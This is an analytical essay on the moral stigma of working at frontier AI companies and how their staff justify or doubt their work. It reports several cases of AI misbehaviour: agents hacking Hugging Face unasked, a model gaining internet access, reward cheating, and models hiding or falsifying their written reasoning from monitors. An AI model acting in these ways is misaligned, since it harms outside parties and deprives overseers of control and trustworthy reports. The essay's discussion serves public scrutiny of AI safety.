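| Companies train models on books and art without permission | Paying for licences | Core only if the companies can't train models any other way |
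| Armed forces use the models | Turning down military customers | Core only for a company that depends on those customers |
| AI agents break into other organizations' systems | Repairing the damage and preventing a repeat | Event |

Single incidents can reinforce a core stigma. Benton mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He saw this as a sign of worse to come, because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Someone who saw the hack as merely a mistake might be satisfied with an apology.

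The breadth and depth of the stigma also depend on who is judging. A critic who expects AI to cause human extinction sees training a more capable model as thoroughly wrong, so the stigma is pervasive, like an embalmer's. Someone who is only uneasy about AI sees a slight taint across the same work, so the stigma is diluted, like a used-car salesperson's. A critic who objects only to the military contracts would attach a compartmentalized stigma to an engineer who occasionally works on them.

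The taint of working at a frontier AI company is almost purely moral, as it is for bankers and lawyers. Observers may blame AI developers more because many of them could work elsewhere.

### Do outsiders judge safety staff differently?

A stranger would probably think better of someone who tests AI models for dangers than of someone who makes them more powerful. Committed critics see less difference between the two, and some think worse of the tester.

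These critics argue that safety work inside the companies mostly helps them go faster. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell. The critics add that safety teams improve a company's image and give hesitant recruits a reason to join. Bengio makes a milder version of this argument when he writes that safety efforts at the companies "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race".

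The example shows that safety research can have commercial uses, but not that it does more harm than good. A method that makes a chatbot both more useful and less likely to help a poisoner does some harm by speeding up the race and some good by reducing the danger. Whether a safety researcher should stay in her job depends on the size of each effect, and outsiders can seldom measure either.

Safety staff are also more exposed to blame in one respect, because they know the arguments about the danger better than anyone else at the company. If critics ask a safety researcher why she stays despite believing the risk is serious, she can't say, as a salesperson could, that she had never looked into extinction risk.

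### Is it worse to work in AI than in tobacco?

One participant in the online debate argued that working at an AI company requires less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, even though AI could do much more harm. The writer who had called for shaming replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion. In this writer's view, AI staff think themselves better than tobacco staff only because campaigners have spent decades stigmatizing tobacco.

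The comparison sets a known death toll against a possible one. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths,

or ten years of deaths from tobacco. At 0.1%, it would be one year's worth. These figures leave out the lives that AI might save through medicine, as well as everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Another participant, who thought future people mattered enormously, conceded that the case for slowing AI would be a lot weaker without them. And the sums concern a whole industry. One employee's share depends on how far her work changes the risk, and she may even reduce it.

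The first participant raised a different objection, that such sums are the wrong way to judge people who don't believe the risk is large. People who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, for instance, were not unusually wicked, whatever came of it later. This participant agreed that failing to take the warnings seriously is a stain on someone's character, but thought most people would fail in the same way. Someone else answered that most people never seek a job with so much influence over others, and that those who do have a greater duty to find out whether they are doing harm.

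Both sides have a point because they are judging different things. The harm done by the work depends on the facts about AI, but the worker's blame also depends on what she could reasonably have known. Tobacco executives denied the danger of their product for decades, but Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its staff can't complain that their employer hid the possibility. They can still think the risk is small, or that their own work lowers it.

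### The argument over shaming developers

The writer who wanted to stigmatize AI developers had two main arguments. The first was that if campaigners say an industry is gambling with children's lives but stay friendly with the people who run it, ordinary people will conclude that the campaigners don't mean it. The second was that gentler methods had failed. Safety experts had spent ten years talking politely to AI developers, and some had taken jobs at the companies to steer them, yet the technology was advancing faster than ever and salaries kept rising.

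The credibility argument is the weaker one. Someone can sincerely fear nuclear war without shunning physicists from Livermore, either because he doubts that shunning works or because he thinks the physicists are honestly mistaken. The argument about failed persuasion is better, since stigma does seem to drive some of the best recruits away from law firms with fossil-fuel clients. AI companies might suffer more than law firms because they depend on a small number of skilled people, though they can also afford to offer those people a great deal of money.

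Several participants were willing to condemn the work but not the workers. They thought that calling a person evil closes off conversation and makes it harder for that person to change their mind gradually. They also pointed out that it is hard to make amends to someone you wrongly helped ostracize. Even Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he had no "confident answer" about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. He was confident only that anyone who tries must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

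Shaming may also be ineffective. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, joined the debate as one of the people being shamed. After another participant brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, the researcher said he found such comparisons abhorrent and that they did not make him want to talk to the people making them. His reaction proves little by itself, since the targets of a stigma have an obvious reason to say that it won't work. But the protests at Livermore strengthened at least one weapons scientist's convictions.

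If shaming succeeded, the employees most likely to leave an AI company would probably be those with the most moral concern, as in the Zurich experiments. The company might then go on building the same models with staff who worried less about them. Those who want to stigmatize the work can reply that worried employees have not slowed the companies down, so losing them would matter little.

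## Which justifications do frontier AI companies and their staff give?

The leaders of the big AI companies have explained for years why they build a technology that they call dangerous. Most of their reasons fit the techniques that Ashforth and Kreiner described, but that does not make the reasons false. Published statements show only what a company wants recruits, investors and critics to hear, and its staff may tell themselves something different.

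### Curing disease and getting there first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts medicine first among his reasons for building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade.

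Ashforth and Kreiner call this infusing. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if Amodei's forecast is right, delaying AI by even a year would lead to a great many more deaths. Critics who want AI to arrive later have to accept those deaths or doubt the forecast.

The forecast doesn't settle the argument, because a company could build AI only for biology. The frontier companies instead build general systems that can also break into computers. Amodei's argument therefore also requires that the cures depend on general systems. That may be true, since planning and running research takes broad abilities, but it is the part of his case that most needs evidence.

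The other common reframing is that a careful developer should lead because others will build AI anyway. Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that became public through their later lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

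The tobacco recruiter who wanted good citizens in the industry reasoned in much the same way.

### Safer than rivals, and low risk for now

Anthropic's leaders also recalibrate by comparing the company with its competitors. Amodei says it has tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and also "insufficient to meet the moment". If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, that is a good reason to prefer it to them, but it doesn't answer critics who think all of these companies are too dangerous.

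Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, distinguished the danger of future AI from that of present models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his public reply of 9 September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

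Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. Maxwell also presents Hubinger's 10% estimate as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", but the post the article quotes doesn't include that condition.

Hubinger's two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. An engineer could still use the second to tell herself that her work is harmless because the model she is training this year won't kill anyone. But companies use each model to help build the next, so she also needs to ask how her work changes the risk from later models.

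Hubinger hardly minimizes the danger. He recalibrates mostly with the words "trying its best", by which he judges the company on its effort rather than its results. He also has a good reason to stay, because his job is to find the missing plan. Many of his colleagues, including those who make the models more capable, don't have that reason.

### Interesting problems, safety research and pledged money

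Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, used to answer questions about its dangers by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He would say that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. According to the *New York Times*, he had stopped saying this by the time he left Google in 2023. The remark is an example of refocusing, much like the Livermore scientists' talk of supercomputers.

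Safety research is harder to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a charitable funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Carlsmith's own job is safety work, so citing safety is not refocusing. A salesperson would be refocusing if she mentioned the safety team to avoid discussing what she sells, as a Marlboro salesman might mention the chemist who makes nicotine pouches.

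Carlsmith's career also helps show which came first, the job or the belief. Before joining Anthropic, he spent almost seven years at the funder investigating hypotheses he sums up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", so his job at Anthropic cannot be the source of his belief that AI is dangerous. It is harder to know whether he thought joining an AI company would help before he considered joining one.

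Some justifications concern what people will do with the money. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Such gifts can do a lot of good without making an AI model any safer, so using them to defend the work is refocusing. The pledges do weaken the accusation that the founders are in it for the money. But the gifts will be worth more if the company's value rises, so even a generous founder has a reason to keep the company growing.

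None of these people mentioned salary or prestige among their reasons, although both probably influence who takes the jobs.

### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In Stanciuc's account, Coxon described similar reasoning among researchers at AI companies, saying that they see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Maxwell reports that Coxon thought this was more true of Anthropic than of OpenAI, where he believed many people had not grasped what was at stake.

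As a defence of an entire company, the argument needs four premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| If the company stopped, others would soon build equally dangerous AI | Rivals with similar models and no intention of stopping | Rivals that slow down when the leader does, or an agreement that binds them all |
| The company is more careful than the rivals that would replace it | Independent tests in which its models and security do better | Evidence that it takes the same risks when a competitor gets close |
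| Its care changes what happens | Rivals or governments adopting its precautions | A less careful company building the dangerous system anyway |
| It removes more danger than it adds by speeding up the race | Signs that rivals would move just as fast without it | Rivals cutting their safety tests short to keep up with it |

The first premise is partly right. Several companies can already train very capable models, so one company's departure would not end development. But it could delay the most dangerous systems, by up to six months if the nearest rival is six months behind. Amodei now argues that safety work needs this kind of time, so he can't also treat a few months as worthless. He could reply that a less careful rival would waste that time.

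Expecting others to continue can help make them do so, as in the nuclear arms race. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable", but criticizes the belief in inevitable doom as self-fulfilling. The same criticism applies to his own claim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

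Some signs suggest that rivals might slow down together. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Maxwell reports that in July more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter urging the American government to create measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. A favourable reply does not commit a chief executive to anything, and an American law would not bind a company in China. Still, the claim that rivals will never stop is harder to defend when some of them say they are willing to.

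The history of these companies casts doubt on the second premise. Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. In 2021, Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, started xAI. These three companies can't each be more careful than the other two, although all three could be more careful than a fourth. Founders are also poor judges of whether their own company is more careful, since few people start a company expecting to be reckless.

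Some evidence supports the third premise. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. This is roughly what a race to the top should look like. However, companies that copy one another's precautions may also copy decisions to weaken them.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. A made-up example shows why it matters so much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that the careful company has a 40% chance of taking the lead if it competes. Competing then lowers the risk to

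0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13%.

If the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds one percentage point to the risk, the total is 14% and the careful company has still helped. If it adds three points, the total is 16%, and the world would have been safer without the company, even though it was more careful than its rivals.

#### One employee's version

Individual employees also make this argument about hiring, saying that if an engineer turns down a job, the company will offer it to the next candidate. But the company presumably preferred her because it expected her to do the job better, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High salaries also suggest that good replacements are scarce.

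A safety researcher can reverse the argument that someone else would do her job anyway, and say that the next candidate might care less about safety. This is a sound reason to take the job if she will have some influence over safety. But an employee can't consistently say that her work does no harm because she is replaceable and that the same job does good because her replacement would do it worse.

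#### The best case on each side

A careful defender would say that several companies will probably, rather than inevitably, develop dangerous AI within a few years of one another, and that the danger depends heavily on how they train, test and release it. Amodei argues in his November essay that people are wrong to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A company can decide how to train, test and release only the models it builds. By building them, it also learns about failures first-hand, and governments listen to it. A pause by careful companies might make later progress more abrupt, because computer chips would keep improving during the pause.

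Her opponent's best answer is that competition erodes the caution that was supposed to justify competing. To have any influence, a careful company has to keep up with its rivals, which takes investors and speed, and every precaution that slows it down puts its lead at risk. If it gives up those precautions one at a time, it becomes another company that its rivals cite as their reason to hurry. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved appears to believe both that the risk is real and that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least about it.

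The defender can reply that care does not always fade. The companies' actions under pressure are better evidence of whether it does than their statements.

### Do the companies act on their reasons?

Outsiders can judge both workers and companies by whether they say what would undermine their justifications, respond to evidence and make sacrifices. But a company's decisions may reflect a compromise among people who disagree.

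#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. According to *Time*, the new policy still provided for a delay if the company's leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

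The reason is consistent with the argument that others will build AI anyway. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so their existence can't explain why the promise made sense then and not in 2026. The company could fairly say it had hoped rivals or governments would adopt similar limits by now. Even so, a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before outsiders could see whether the company would keep it. The people who would lose most from a delay also judge whether the new condition applies.

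Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes why he changed his mind. Amodei thinks a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. Since then, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, including at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do.

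Amodei's change of recommendation looks like a response to evidence, since he named particular events as the reason. Karpf suspects that self-interest also played a part. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and it boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but calling for a common slowdown was not much of a sacrifice. Slowing down alone would have been stronger evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic's February policy had made that less likely.

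Ball also points to an admission that counts in Amodei's favour. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He used this to argue for outside evaluators, who could find things that Anthropic would rather not publish.

#### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. *Axios* reported the pause together with the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

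In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI described its changes. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

These pauses count for more than a statement of concern, because training time is valuable and competitors did not have to stop as well. They also weaken the claim that no company can stop alone, at least for a period of eleven days. But OpenAI treated the problem much as a company treats an event stigma, by repairing a failure and resuming work. The pauses show that it will stop when containment fails, but not whether any discovery would persuade it to give up building a more capable model.

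#### Limits on how far AI may go

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to *The Next Web*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

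Unlike most of the earlier arguments for going first, the proposal includes a condition under which OpenAI would stop. Its value depends on how the companies measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction.

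Kaplan responded within days by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

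In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, and it can say that Anthropic is not close enough or not the kind of project it had in mind. Outsiders can't easily prove otherwise because the charter leaves so much to OpenAI's judgement. To be useful, such a promise would need a test that a competitor or a government could apply.

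Both companies have therefore changed course in response to events, and OpenAI has made some sacrifice to do so. But neither has yet kept a promise that required a large sacrifice when a competitor's progress gave it a reason not to.

### Interviews with people who build AI

Most of the statements so far come from executives and well-known researchers. In several studies, less prominent AI workers described how they think about the ethics of their jobs, but none of the studies includes a sample identified as staff from frontier AI companies.

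*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Vaast uses "moral ambivalence" to mean the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. This differs from an embalmer's ambivalence about the occupation itself, because a developer could be proud of her profession and still not know whether to build a particular product. Vaast describes the participants as AI developers, a label that covers far more people than the staff of a few leading companies.

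*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, some of whom took part in both 2021 and 2023. Anthis and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn events about AI. The participants included data scientists and researchers, but also consultants, a lawyer and a diplomat. The paper lists their occupations and countries but not their employers. Their difficulties included deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society and weighing competing goals. One of the main debates was whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

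*Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity* (Bennett, 2025) may come closest of these studies to examining a frontier company. It combines interviews with 23 practitioners and observation of one who worked in an industry AI lab. The practitioners relied on intuition and rules of thumb when the right course was unclear. Observing one person in one lab can't show what is typical of OpenAI or Anthropic.

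In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) asked 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents to discuss invented business dilemmas. Some considered AI a neutral tool and held the customer responsible. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" The Swedish arms assembler said much the same about guns. Others disagreed, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

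The comparison with note-taking software works badly for AI agents because they choose many of their own steps, and the customer may not know what those steps are. OpenAI had no customer to blame when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Roberts and Zarrin sorted participants' answers into three styles of reasoning, centred on customers, design or ethics, and found that most participants had a preferred style. The sorting was not entirely stable, since they quote an engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning but elsewhere describe the same person as consistently focused on customers. They asked about dilemmas in using AI agents, not about whether anyone should build them, so participants had no need to defend the industry itself.

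An employee can also avoid responsibility by leaving ethics to somebody else in the company. *Excuses, excuses*, a philosophical article, argues that the market makes AI developers central to the business but marginal as moral agents, which lets them work without thinking about their responsibilities. It calls this morally unjustifiable. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar at a technology organization where a governance team was promoting responsible AI (RAI). The data scientists mostly considered the subject irrelevant to their work. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and one team filled in its assessment forms afterwards just to show clients that it had complied.

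Nahar and colleagues then tested whether vivid stories would make such workers think harder about harm. They used AI to write stories about unexpected harms, such as a maintenance system that neglects the one lift a disabled employee depends on. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found more kinds. Some AI workers who seem untroubled may therefore have no justification at all, because nobody has shown them a harm they recognize as their own doing.

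## How do AI companies and their staff respond to criticism and doubt?

The data scientists who thought responsible AI was irrelevant to their work had rarely considered how their models might hurt someone. At frontier AI companies, by contrast, some of the people in charge of safety say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. They have some of the usual protections against stigma, such as friends who accept them and rivals they can think less of. But taint management theory doesn't predict that workers will publicize the worst thing about their job.

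### Friends, rivals and "doomers"

A firefighter's crew shields him from stigma because its members all think well of the job. AI researchers' friends are more divided, and some are among the companies' harshest critics. A researcher's housemate may tell her that her employer shouldn't exist, though this probably hurts less if the housemate still likes her.

The evidence about these friendships is anecdotal and comes mostly from people arguing online about whether to work at the companies. Nobody seems to have lived among AI researchers as Gusterson did among Livermore's weapons scientists. One participant advised anyone who takes such a job to keep enough friends outside the company to have their support if they leave. Someone who coaches researchers described a client at a frontier AI company who used to keep quiet when he disagreed with colleagues. After two conversations with the coach,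 he began to hold his ground with people he looked up to. The coach was looking for clients and may have exaggerated the improvement, but admired colleagues are plausibly harder to contradict than strangers.

Workers can also protect themselves by comparing their employer with a worse one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes how Anthropic has presented itself as more responsible than OpenAI since its founders left that company. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked at both companies. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pressing ahead.

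An engineer who thinks a rival is reckless can feel better about herself, as correctional officers do when they look down on inmates, but she also has a reason to work faster. She may be right about the rival. Coxon himself said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners.

Critics also accuse AI developers of dismissing opponents as "doomers" or "Luddites". Ashforth and Kreiner would call this condemning the condemners, since it treats a belief about risk as a defect of temperament. But these critics tend not to quote any employee, so it is hard to know how common the habit is at frontier companies. It would be awkward at Anthropic, where Hubinger, the head of alignment science, gives a high estimate of the chance of extinction. Coxon called the word "doom" silly because leading figures in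 the industry have said publicly that they take extinction seriously. Some critics also ask researchers to say "company" instead of "lab", which sounds more innocent. One reader objected that these substitutions presuppose that the critics are right.

### Hiring people who already believe

A company that hires people who already believe in its mission has less need to teach them an ideology. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they already thought AI was dangerous. Those who joined presumably also thought that a careful company should build it, since people who only thought it was dangerous had little reason to apply.

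Philip Morris's recruiters told students who were uncomfortable with tobacco not to take the job. At an AI company that stresses safety, discomfort with AI may count in an applicant's favor. Outsiders can't tell how strictly these companies select for it, and selection usually loosens as a company grows and has more jobs to fill.

Hiring people who believe in the mission would explain part of the worry that AI companies' staff express openly. A cigarette marketer who says publicly that smoking kills undermines her employer, while an Anthropic researcher who says that AI might kill everyone is repeating the reason her employer gives for existing.

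### Two resignations

Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake. He also said that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

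Fortune's headline refers to what Coxon saw in three years at Anthropic, but he had worked there for only four months and spent most of the three years at OpenAI. He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might gain value if, as sceptics suspect, talk of extinction makes AI products sound all-powerful, but he was certain to lose the Anthropic shares by leaving.

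Neither company immediately answered Fortune's questions about him. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, and it later pointed to its safeguards.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Marks leads research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

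Marks was giving an impression, not the result of a survey. If he is right that senior staff worry more, that counts against the standard theory, which predicts that the people who have had longest to absorb the company's beliefs will be the calmest. Senior staff may worry more because they see more of the unreleased models. They may also have joined when the company hired mostly worried people.

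David Robinson criticized OpenAI's working habits. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and was now rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

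In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures address particular weaknesses. Robinson objected to the pace of work, and OpenAI could take all of these measures without changing that pace.

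Some readers were cynical about Robinson's motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news article, quotes online comments saying that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This information would be useful, since leaving is easier for a rich person, but it would not show whether Robinson was right about the launches. And if only people with savings can afford to speak, the public will hear too little from junior staff.

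### Models that staff would not release

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the doubts went well beyond a few people who had left. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed their employer could safely release its strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

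The sources gave technical reasons for concern. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model is better at earning its reward by cheating. Researchers have also relied on models' written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes leave that reasoning out or make it misleading. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

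OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. Anthropic's objection to internal use as a solution is fair, because its models have taken harmful actions during tests, but its answer doesn't address employees' fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

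"Many employees" is not a measured share, and Mills's sources included people outside the companies. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, but Coxon wrote that executives admit their fear in private and soften their language for the press. Executives may differ, or may show their fear to only some employees.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information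 was.

Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI gave their account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he had heard he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

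A researcher could have broken the information rules for the sake of safety. But the rules can also protect the public, since a leaked training method might help a careless competitor. 凤凰网 quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left in July, as saying that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information these three had shared matters a great deal. Until OpenAI describes that information, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was reasonable.

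The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could be true even if the charge against them was fair, because colleagues will react to what they believe happened. If staff raise fewer safety objections after October, that would support the claim, unless the company had also become safer. People from both companies were still talking to Axios in November, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But employees may also go to a reporter because they no longer trust internal channels.

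### Four explanations for open worry

Staff may talk about the danger because they are trying to decide what to do about it. They may emphasize it to look serious, as Dutch consultants do with their long hours. The talk may instead defuse dissent, because people who have voiced their doubts feel able to carry on. Or it may be a sign that a shared ideology is starting to break down.

| Explanation | What we should expect to see | Evidence so far |
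|---|---|---|
| Real deliberation | Objections change launches and training, and worry follows test results | OpenAI shelved a model called Astra in the week Robinson resigned, after it failed the company's own safety tests |
| A signal of seriousness | People sound more worried to investors, recruits and the press than in private | Coxon reported the reverse |
| A buffer that absorbs dissent | People who voice doubts feel better and stay, while decisions don't change | Hubinger and Marks stayed, but their effect on decisions is unclear |
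| Breakdown of the ideology | Staff reject the company's main justification, distrust executives and leave | Some staff want training to stop, and some distrust executives |

Signalling is a believable explanation because a frightening model is also impressive. 凤凰网 jokes that the standard way to praise a new model is now to slump to the floor as if one had seen a nuclear explosion, and that this is almost part of OpenAI's corporate culture. *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies.

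Aronoff's argument fits executives better than their staff. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, so the alarm drew attention to regulation. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is also poor advertising for a company that markets itself on safety. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened, though people can be frightened and also know that their fear sounds impressive.

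The buffer explanation is harder to rule out. Livermore's scientists had almost no place to discuss ethics together. At an AI company, everyone might discuss extinction over lunch, but the result could be the same if the discussion never delays a launch. An employee could conclude that her doubts are normal, that her bosses share them and that she has therefore done her part. South Australian casino staff got similar comfort from writing reports that nobody acted on.

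A breakdown at Anthropic would look different from the one at Philip Morris in about 2000, when managers withdrew the defence they had taught their staff. Anthropic employees who conclude that nobody can control the strongest models have lost much of the argument for having a careful developer build them, even if they think Anthropic is careful. But a few public resignations among thousands of employees don't show a breakdown. We would need to know how many people leave for this reason and whether that number is rising faster than the workforce.

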